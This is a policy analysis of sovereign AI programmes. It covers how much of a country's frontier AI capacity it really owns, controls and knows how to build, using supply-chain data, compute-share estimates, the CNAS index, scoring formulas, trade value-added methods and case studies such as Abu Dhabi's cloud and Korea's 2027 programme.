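# Measuring how much of a country's frontier AI capacity is its own

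## What sovereign AI programmes claim and what a frontier model requires

Sovereign AI refers to government efforts to build artificial intelligence at home rather than buy all of it from foreign companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's index lists 184 such projects, including data centres, language models and national collections of text. Whatever the form, the announcement of a project leaves open what the country can now do that it could not do before.

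It can be hard to tell how much of a country's AI capacity is its own, even when the terms of a deal are public. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to set up a national supercomputer in India, rated at 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations a second. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the money is Emirati, the chips are American, and Indian rules govern the data, which has to stay in the country. India gains computing power under its own law, but the terms don't show whether Indian engineers could enlarge the machine, or replace it in five years, without Cerebras.

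### What governments want from it

CNAS finds four motives behind these projects, usually mixed together: security, economic gain, language and culture, and autonomy.

For many governments, security comes first. A defence ministry that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud has to worry about leaks and remote interference, and few countries would be comfortable letting an adversary's technology run a power grid or an emergency service (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, 2026). Export controls have added to the worry by showing that a supplier state can cut others off. The economic reasons are investment, jobs and productivity, and Joshi reports that Abu Dhabi's leadership also wants growth to replace declining oil and gas revenue. Language matters most where the leading models work poorly in people's own languages. Sarvam, a model project supported by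 the Indian government, aims to cover all 22 of the country's national languages. Autonomy, the broadest of the four reasons, is the wish not to depend on the United States or China, whatever the immediate use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds soft power and treats it as Singapore's main reason.

These aims have very different requirements. Better Tamil or Arabic may need only further training of a foreign model. A hospital service that has to keep running through a diplomatic dispute needs machines and software that work without the supplier's support. The number of jobs depends on how much of the spending stays in the country. Autonomy in the strong sense would mean being able to replace and improve the whole supply chain, which Tanner and colleagues judge structurally infeasible for almost any country because a few firms and places control too many of the necessary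 links.

### From chip design to a working model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the work and materials behind such models into 137 elements. Eleven steps cover the essentials, and the first five produce the accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models.

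Nvidia, an American company, leads in chip design. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators, as does Huawei in China. Making the chips requires specialised equipment, most importantly a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity for fabrication, in which a factory uses this equipment to produce the processor. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside it and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC also leads in packaging, which joins the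 processor and memory into one unit, with its own process, CoWoS.

Memory and packaging held back production in 2025, though they get less public attention than chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of each that year, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. A country that acquired a leading-edge factory would therefore still need memory and packaging to make frontier accelerators. In May, CNAS (2026) called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

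The sixth step is the data centre, which houses, cools and powers the accelerators. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need around 100 megawatts before cooling. The biggest operators are the US companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Electricity comes from local grids and generators, and is probably the input a country is most likely to have at home. The next step is training software, which splits one calculation across thousands of chips and keeps them synchronised. Most developers use Nvidia's CUDA together with PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, while Google and Huawei maintain software for their own chips.

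The remaining steps are easiest to follow in the case of A.X K1, a Korean language model that SK Telecom and its partners completed in December 2025 with government funding. The CNAS index describes it in unusual detail. The team first assembled about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data from web pages, computer code, books, Korean PDF files and machine-generated text. No supplier dominates training data the way TSMC dominates chip fabrication. Much of the world's training text comes from the public web, where English is plentiful and most other languages are scarce.

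Pre-training came next. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software corrects its errors by adjusting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for any one token. The run lasted about 73 days, on 1,024 and later 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and researchers measure it either in operations (FLOP) or in accelerators of a stated type. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, so this run took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations if the model saw each token once. According to Epoch AI, frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which is at least ten times as many as the Korean run used. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in pre-training,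 followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Post-training turns a predictor of text into something that follows instructions. The companies that lead in pre-training also lead in post-training. SK Telecom's team trained A.X K1 further on example answers, merged several versions of it, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SK Telecom then published the weights, making A.X K1 an open-weight model that anyone can download, run, and fine-tune, which means train further on new data. Most countries with model projects fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model, at a fraction of the cost of building their own.

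Serving is the last step, and it continues for as long as the model is in use, because accelerators have to run the model for every user request. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are leading suppliers of cloud compute. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

A.X K1's developers, corpus and training recipe are Korean. Its accelerators are an American design that TSMC fabricates, though the memory inside them may well have come from SK Hynix, a sister company of SK Telecom. Judging how much of a model is a country's own therefore means checking each step of the supply chain, which national strategies rarely do. Liu and Turobov draw on a review of 117 policy and regulatory documents, mostly national ones, that covers 137 elements of the supply chain. They report that about a third of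 all references to these elements concern just four: public subsidy, standards and governance venues, rules on hosting and data, and national or specialised datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned, and these tend to involve materials, chip design, packaging and networking hardware.

The United States also depends on foreign supplies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy comes from China, which also holds about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking.

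### Who has the computing power

Writing on the subject often credits the United States with about 75% of the world's AI compute and China with 15%. CSET (2026) says the United States "controls" its share, while *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, says it "hosts" the same 75%. "Hosts" is accurate, because the figures match Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters by the country where they stand. An American company's data centre in Finland would count as Finnish. The underlying database, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025 and has since been retired. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who worked with Epoch AI's data treated the Chinese entries as lower bounds.

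A newer estimate uses customs records, which give a good idea of where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. On this basis, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, gives two more figures from the same release. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips. The drop from the earlier 15% to 10% is not evidence that China lost ground, since the two estimates use different methods.

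The Chinese share is even smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and the five US hyperscalers owned over 70%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). The world stock is around 20 million, so including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines "China" as companies based in the country, so the category does not stand for the Chinese state.

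None of these shares measures the ability to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A country with 3% of the world's accelerators could still be unable to run one large training job if those accelerators were spread across forty commercial clouds.

### What a wrong reading costs

A government that overrates its AI capacity will rely on capacity it does not have. Song and colleagues want states to have enough domestic capability, and credible enough fallback options, to keep health care and national security running if outside access fails. They also warn that technology companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", in the form of local clouds and hardware bundles that appear to give states control but deepen their dependence. A ministry that treats such a bundle as its fallback may discover only in an emergency that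 it isn't one. Tanner and colleagues also expect some sovereign systems to become stranded or underused investments. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the release of the last frontier model trained on it, so a national data centre whose owner cannot buy new chips will be useful for frontier training for a few years at most.

Underrating domestic capacity also does harm. Officials who dismiss every project with a foreign part may let a team like SK Telecom's disperse, even though its experience of a large training run would stay useful longer than any one shipment of chips. Or they may fund a chip factory when the country needed a medical model suited to its patients.

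Outsiders can misread the same projects. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but the American company Oracle operates it. A forecaster who counts those chips as Emirati frontier capacity may treat the UAE as a rival developer when it is so far a customer. Leaving the chips out, however, would ignore whatever Emirati engineers learn from working with Oracle's engineers.

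Officials who design export controls can choose the wrong policy if they misjudge how much of a country's AI capacity is its own. If they see an impressive system assembled from imports and assume the country could have built it alone, they will conclude that the controls have failed and may abandon them while a cut-off would still work. If instead the country can already make its own replacements, a ban changes little and the exporter loses sales and influence. Estimates of China's share of world AI computing range from 5% to 18% depending on how it is counted, so two officials can agree on the facts about the chips and still disagree about whether the controls work.

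## Location, ownership, control and know-how

Some estimates of China's share of AI compute count chips located in China, while others count chips that Chinese companies own. Both are reasonable, because calling an AI asset domestic can mean at least four things: it is on national soil, a national firm or the state owns it, the state can direct or modify it, or the country's own people know how to make its successor. An asset can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others, so it matters which one a government or analyst means.

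### Four meanings of "domestic"

Location is the easiest of the four to check. A data centre on national soil is subject to local courts, taxes and safety rules, but it is also exposed to the country's physical risks. *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Oracle is wary of publishing the locations of its new sites because Iran has targeted several data centres in the Gulf. Oracle also offers "digital embassies", in which a state gives up location but tries to keep control by storing its data abroad under its own law.

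Ownership decides who can sell the asset, who collects the profit and who chooses the next investment. But the asset can be in another country, and a private owner can refuse its own government. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) mentions the dispute in which Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for certain purposes. Anthropic is American by location, ownership and know-how, yet the US government could not simply order it to allow those uses.

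*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes control as being able to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act on them within local limits and policies. For a model, control includes changing how it behaves. A ministry that runs Meta's open-weight Llama on its own servers can retrain it and decide who uses it, although Meta made the model and the ministry may have nobody who could train a comparable one.

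Foreign governments can also have control over a country's AI chips. In November 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati group G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approval depends on G42 meeting security and reporting requirements, and a bureau of the department monitors compliance. The chips would be Emirati property, but the US government would keep some control over how G42 handles them. Outsiders cannot tell how much, which is one reason the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for the requirements to be published.

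Know-how is the ability to design, build and repair the next version. Many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work in London, so Britain has a good deal of know-how without owning the models. Kazakhstan is closer to having a model without the know-how. Its national model, AlemLLM, reportedly has a proprietary Chinese base, and the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Know-how is the slowest of the four to acquire and the hardest to measure.

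### The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud

Abu Dhabi's project is a useful test because whether it counts as the emirate's own depends on which of the four meanings is used. Oracle operates the cloud for the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, according to CNAS. Core42, a G42 company, provides the underlying infrastructure, and the consultancy Deloitte manages the implementation.

The listed budget of $3.54 billion is much too large for some 4,000 accelerators. It is converted from AED 13 billion, which the Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government* gives as the budget for the emirate's whole digital strategy for 2025–2027. The strategy also pays for administrative software across the government, more than 200 AI applications and training for citizens. The UAE government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* cites the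 same AED 13 billion in describing a different sovereign cloud, from Microsoft and Core42. If we assume that each accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, 4,000 would cost $200 million, or about 6% of the listed budget.

Location is easy to settle because the machines are in Abu Dhabi. They are there for other users as well as the government. Oracle (2025) announced them as an expansion of its Abu Dhabi cloud region, whose customers include energy companies, banks, hospitals, airlines and telecoms firms.

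Ownership is less clear. CNAS lists the Department as the government owner, while Oracle presents the cluster as part of its own region. Nvidia describes a "dedicated region" (Oracle's term for a cloud it sets up for a single customer) on Core42's infrastructure. CNAS's entry may therefore combine two systems, one for the government and one for Oracle's general customers. The announcements don't name the owner of the chips in either system.

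The government has some control. Its data stays in the emirate, and it chooses which public bodies move to the cloud and what they use it for. The political scientist Stephen Krasner calls power over what crosses a border "interdependence sovereignty", and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies the term to data flows. But Oracle runs the cloud from day to day, and both Oracle and Nvidia are subject to American law.

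Know-how is the weakest of the four here. The chips, the cloud platform and the personnel and finance software are all American designs. Nvidia says that 25 government bodies with over 15,000 daily users have started using the system since its first rollout in December 2024, for tasks such as matching job candidates to posts and vetting suppliers. This gives officials useful experience with AI, but it doesn't teach engineers how to build a cluster.

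The teams that have built Emirati models are a better place to look for the country's know-how than the Oracle cluster is. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) cites Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, and Jais-13B, which G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university made with the American company Cerebras. The government is still adding foreign suppliers. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of agreements with OpenAI that followed a November meeting between the crown prince and the company's chief executive.

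### Headquarters and territory

Liu and Turobov, of the University of Cambridge, separate location from company nationality across the whole AI supply chain. Their November 2026 study sorts the chain's 137 elements into 14 layers and records each country's "positions". A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies it, wherever the firm makes it. It has a territorial position if anyone, domestic or foreign, mines, makes or delivers the element inside its borders.

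Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies but only one through production and operations on its soil. Vietnam holds one through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including assembling and testing chips for other companies. This gives the two governments different options in a crisis. Vietnam can inspect a plant, tax it or stop its exports, but it can't decide where the owner builds the next one. Switzerland can put pressure on head offices, but most of the relevant factories are subject to other countries' laws. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's nationality nor its location establishes government control. These links don't establish know-how either, since a foreign-owned plant can train local engineers for years or employ them only for routine work.

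The counts also don't measure how much each position matters. Helium and chip design each count as one element, and a country gets one position for an element whether it has one supplier or ten. Nine positions could matter less than the one the Netherlands gets for ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities add a third level in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). For nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market, they look at where the computing is and at the nationalities of the data centre's owner and the chip vendor. A data centre in Finland that a French company owns and fills with Nvidia chips would be Finnish, French and American at the three levels. Even the first level excludes most countries. Researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.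 Only 132 of these have AI accelerators, and they are in 33 countries, 24 of which have infrastructure for training.

### What the CNAS index can show

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most complete list of government projects. To count as government-backed, a project needs both a document, such as a contract or a law, and a government contribution, such as money, land or computing time. A press release about a "strategic partnership" isn't enough. If the budget is public, the government must put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget isn't public, CNAS's researchers judge by the size of the project and evidence that public resources reach it.

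The index excludes the United States and China, anything from before December 2022, and purchases of ordinary commercial AI services. Computing projects must have their machines in the country or region, while model and data projects may use machines abroad. Every computing project in the index is therefore domestic in location, and only ownership, control and know-how can vary.

By mid-2026 the CNAS list had 184 projects in 67 countries. Infrastructure made up 59% of them, models 32% and data 9%. Two in five countries had only one project. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the accelerators for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies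 only moves its exposure to another layer of American technology.

These figures are good evidence that dependence is common, but they can't show how much of it there is, because they rely on what projects disclose. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the first release in April 2026 and the August update. That rise isn't necessarily evidence of growing independence, because entries can omit foreign partners. CNAS's entry for A.X K1, for example, names eleven partners, all Korean, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. Nvidia should be listed, because CNAS's rules count a supplier of critical hardware as a partner even without a formal agreement.

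Other projects haven't chosen their hardware or haven't disclosed it. 1HealthAI, a Spanish health project with a budget of $97.1 million, plans a dedicated AI supercomputer. Its partners are all Spanish or European, and its accelerators are listed as "not specified". Their supplier will very probably be foreign. At least 45% of infrastructure projects use Nvidia chips, and the true share is probably higher because some projects don't specify their hardware.

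The money totals are even less reliable. CNAS says that they combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending, and that its sources often don't distinguish among them. By these totals, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment. If the UAE's total includes the full AED 13 billion for Abu Dhabi's digital strategy, as the entry suggests, some of that lead comes from spending on office software. Counting projects instead avoids this problem but gives a $4.2 million computing grant in Cape Town the same weight as a national supercomputer.

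### Adding the scores together

Analysts often want one number or label per country. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) summarises a study that rates 12 countries and blocs on their control over AI capabilities and their ability to sustain them through shocks. The study covers six parts of the supply chain, from energy to models, and rates both South Korea and the UAE as "partially sovereign". South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has trained a large model from scratch, while the UAE buys its accelerators and pays an American company to operate some of them. The shared label may be correct, but it omits most of what an export-control official would want to know.

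Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, show how such a number can work. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), model autonomy (M) and fit with national languages and values (N). Their sovereignty index is a weighted sum:

S = aD + bC + cM + dN

The weights a, b, c and d add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Two governments with the same assets but different priorities would get different scores, so the index is more useful to a finance ministry planning its budget than to an outsider comparing countries.

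A weighted sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose an analyst gives a national AI cloud 0.9 for location, 0.9 for ownership, 0.6 for control and 0 for know-how. With equal weights, the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.6. A weakest-link rule instead takes the lowest score, here 0. A second country's cloud that scores 0.6 in all four areas has the same average but a minimum of 0.6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is never below the minimum or above the average.

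| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The average is right when the parts can substitute for one another. If a government wants AI spending to support local employment, construction jobs can make up for missing software jobs. When every part is necessary, the minimum is the right measure. A hospital's AI system needs power, working chips, software and people to maintain it, and an excellent power supply can't make up for a lapsed software licence.

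Singh and Sengupta partly recognise this problem. They add a bonus for having data (D) and compute (C) together, so that model autonomy is M = 1 − e^(−rx) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1. Here x is spending on models, r is how productively the country turns that spending into capability, and θ is the size of the bonus. Their formula still lets a country with no compute score highly, although they write that model control is hard to achieve if either data or compute lags. Such a country gets no bonus, but if rx is 2 it scores 0.86 for model autonomy. If it also scores 0.9 for data and 0.9 for language and values, its sovereignty index with equal weights is 0.67.

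The weakest-link rule ignores every improvement except one in the lowest score, and a single bad measurement can decide the result. Applied to the whole supply chain, it would also put nearly every country at or close to zero, since even the United States has no maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The rule becomes informative once the analyst names a task and a period, such as running a tax agency's existing model for a year without foreign help. Far fewer parts are then necessary, and countries will differ in which of them they have.

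### The case for partial sovereignty

If no country can score well on everything, it may make sense for each to choose where to be strong. CSET calls this partial sovereignty and argues that officials too often talk as if a country must be either self-sufficient or fully open. Singapore, for instance, builds its own models for Southeast Asian languages while working with American and Chinese cloud companies. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependence layer by layer, intervenes where it realistically can, finds additional suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it move its data and software elsewhere.

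In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli (2026) also regards self-sufficiency as out of reach for most countries. But he asks for more than the freedom to choose among suppliers. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and the capacities to understand and develop them are forms of know-how.

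One argument for partial sovereignty is that a country that insists on domestic technology usually has to accept something worse, at least for a while. Switzerland's Apertus model, trained from scratch, performs well below the frontier, yet the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models. The loss in performance can be small for a narrow task like this, but it would be large for a government that wants the best available coding or research model.

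Singh and Sengupta put the trade-off into a formula. They assume that the benefits of openness to foreign technology grow quickly at first and then level off, while the cost of exposure rises in a straight line. The best level of openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g the size of the benefits, k how early they arrive, p the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ how much the government minds it. With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 10 and λp = 0.8, the best level is about 0.53. If a diplomatic crisis doubles λp, it falls to about 0.21. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government's best policy can change sharply when its view of a supplier changes, even though data centres and contracts take years to alter. Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or complete openness is rarely best. That depends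 on the shape of their curves and on values that nobody has measured, and a cut-off is more like a cliff than a straight line.

"Partial" sovereignty can describe almost any country's position. A state that owns one small cluster and rents everything else is partially sovereign, and so is South Korea. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that a country, or several together, should own at least enough computing to make its rules credible and its dependence reversible, because a supplier can ignore the rules of a government with no fallback when they matter most. Brookings, which also gives advice on this question, has a possible conflict of interest because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to it and could gain if countries settle for interdependence. Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings. The concentration of the supply chain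 supports the claim that full self-sufficiency is infeasible, but it gives less support to any particular view of how much dependence is acceptable.

Companies already sell partial sovereignty. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and a selection from smaller firms. They found that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. The offers keep records in the country and give some local developers access to accelerators for the first time. But a customer that builds everything on Nvidia's systems would have to rewrite a lot of code to leave, and one that adopts OpenAI's models can't inspect or modify the underlying technology. The review relies on public documents and is deliberately selective, so it doesn't establish how often such dependence has hurt customers.

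The cloud offers differ most in who has control. In the simplest, the American company owns and operates everything but lets the customer hold the encryption keys, so the company can't read the data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order is possible.

In other offers, local people run the cloud. The French defence company Thales has a majority stake in S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, so ownership and daily control are French while the know-how is Google's. Amazon owns all of its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, but only staff who live in the EU operate it. Meinhardt and colleagues think this arrangement gives weaker legal protection against foreign demands for data than a cloud with a local owner. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would turn such distinctions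 into rules. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers, whose requirements for European ownership and location depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

The strictest commercial offer is a cloud run by local staff with security clearance, with no connection to the supplier's network and sometimes none to the internet. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers. This kind of cloud is the most likely to keep running during a diplomatic dispute, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is. Its owner will still have to buy the next generation of chips from the same few companies.

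## Domestic content in chips and data centres

A country that builds a national data centre spends much of the money on foreign supplies. Trade economists faced the same problem long before AI. A laptop exported from China for $1,000 adds less than $1,000 to Chinese incomes if its processor and screen came from abroad. Economists therefore measure domestic content, the share of a product's value that is added inside the country as wages, profits and taxes. This method is good at tracing where the money goes, but much worse at showing whether a country could keep operating without its foreign suppliers.

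### Value added at home and value passed through

Hummels, Ishii and Yi (1999), in *The Nature and Growth of Vertical Specialization in World Trade*, set out the usual measure. They wanted to track goods that cross several borders on the way to completion, such as Japanese steel that Mexican plants stamp and press for American makers of farm equipment. Their term for the imported content of exports is vertical specialisation, or VS:

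VS = (imported inputs / gross output) × exports

If an industry uses $30 of imported inputs to produce $100 of output and exports $50 of that output, its vertical specialisation (VS) is $15, or 30% of its exports. The other 70% is domestic content.

This simple version misses imports that arrive indirectly, as when a carmaker buys seats from a local firm that imports the fabric. Economists trace these with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The foreign share of a country's exports is then

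VS share = u Aᴹ (I − Aᴰ)⁻¹ X / Xₖ

Aᴹ holds the imported inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, and Aᴰ the domestic ones. X lists exports by industry, Xₖ is their total, I is the identity matrix, and u is a row of ones that adds up the results. Multiplying X by (I − Aᴰ)⁻¹ adds up the exports, the domestic inputs that go into them, the domestic inputs into those inputs, and so on. With a single industry, the inverse becomes ordinary division. Suppose each dollar of output takes 30 cents of imports, 20 cents of domestic inputs and 50 cents of wages and profits. The foreign share is 0.30 / (1 − 0.20) = 37.5%, which is more than the 30% that the firm imports directly because its local suppliers import too.

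Hummels and colleagues found that foreign content made up about 21% of the sampled countries' exports in 1990, a share that had grown by almost 30% since 1970. Their main calculation covers only materials and parts used up in production. It excludes capital goods such as machinery, which they estimated separately.

That omission matters a great deal for AI, because a data centre's accelerators are capital goods. Suppose a hypothetical data centre sells $100 million of AI services a year and spends $10 million of that on imported software and parts. Its accelerators, all imported, cost $200 million and last five years, so they depreciate by $40 million a year. The main formula puts foreign content at 10%, so a government could correctly report 90% domestic content even though every accelerator is imported. Including the accelerators raises foreign content to 50%.

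### The correction for assembly trade

The formula also assumes that an industry uses the same mix of imported inputs for its exports as for its home sales. Koopman, Wang and Wei (2008), in *How Much of Chinese Exports is Really Made In China?*, showed that this assumption is badly wrong for China. More than half of Chinese exports came from processing trade, in which factories import parts free of tariffs, assemble them and ship the finished goods abroad. Goods for Chinese customers contained far fewer imported parts, so an average over all production overstated the domestic content of exports.

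A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose a country makes $150 of ordinary goods with 10% foreign content and exports $50 of them. It also assembles $50 of electronics with 80% foreign content and exports them all. Foreign content is then $55 of the $200 of goods it makes (27.5%), but $45 of the $100 it exports (45%).

Koopman and colleagues solve this by splitting each industry in two. For a single industry, their formulas reduce to

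f_D = m_D / (1 − d_D)

f_P = m_P + d_P f_D

foreign share of exports = (1 − s) f_D + s f_P

Here m is imported inputs and d is domestic inputs, both per unit of output. The subscript D marks ordinary production, P marks processing, and s is processing's share of exports. The foreign content of a processed export includes both the parts the factory imports directly and the foreign content in what it buys locally.

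Statistical offices rarely publish separate tables for the two kinds of production, so Koopman and colleagues estimated them from customs records. They checked the method on Mexico, which publishes such a table. The errors were under three percentage points for manufacturing as a whole, but averaged 14% to 28% of the true figure for processing exports in individual industries.

| China's merchandise exports | 1997 | 2007 |
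|---|---|---|
| Foreign content, uncorrected | 17.6% | 28.7% |
| Foreign content, corrected | 46.0% | 39.4% |
| Domestic content, corrected | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| Domestic content of processing exports only | 20.7% | 37.0% |

The correction changes the level and reverses the trend. China seemed to be growing more dependent on foreign inputs under the old method, but the new one shows that it was growing less dependent. The sectors that sounded most advanced, such as computers and telecommunications equipment, had some of the lowest domestic content, at about 30% or less.

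Koopman and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the domestic content of China's exports to foreign-invested firms buying more of their inputs inside China. Domestic content in the exports of wholly foreign-owned firms rose from 33.4% in 2002 to 44.1% in 2007, while in those of private Chinese firms it fell from 83.9% to 80.8%. Value added counts as domestic if the work happens inside the border, whoever owns the factory, so the rise does not prove that Chinese firms had mastered more of the work.

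### Korea's frontier programme for 2027

South Korea plans to make a state equity investment of 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier AI programme in 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that about 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerators and 800 billion won is for training data. The programme is separate from the existing competition among Korean model developers. It aims for a model close to the best Chinese open ones, because the vice minister in charge considers parity with the richest American companies unrealistic, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

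At most 83% of the state money (3.9 of 4.7 trillion won) could go on an imported product. The more exact budget request, in 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, was 3.85 trillion won for the chips and 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of data, which gives the same percentage. These are the amounts the government requested. The National Assembly added a net 4.1 trillion won to the 2027 budget as a whole when it passed it on 2 December, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

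Some of the chip money will probably stay in Korea. 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*, reports that in July the ministry was discussing a similar sum for the same number of chips under an older scheme, in which cloud companies use the budget to buy the accelerators, install them and run the service.

Rack prices suggest that the non-chip part could be large. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 accelerators and costs about $7.8 million by Morgan Stanley's estimate (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*). At that price, the 139 racks needed for 10,000 accelerators would cost about 1.5 trillion won, less than 40% of the 3.85 trillion. At the $9.1 million that the investment bank Bernstein expects (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*), they would cost 1.7 trillion. The rest may be for networking, data-centre space, several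 years of operation or further price rises, and some of that would be imported too. Officials may also be counting "superchips", which contain two accelerators each, and that would double the hardware bill. The imported share of the state money could therefore be anywhere from about a third to 83%.

The racks may also contain Korean parts, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in Korea can go to Taiwan and come back inside an Nvidia machine. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for 26% of the rack's price. If the whole 3.9 trillion won went on racks and all of the memory's price were Korean value added, the imported share of the programme would fall from 83% to 61%.

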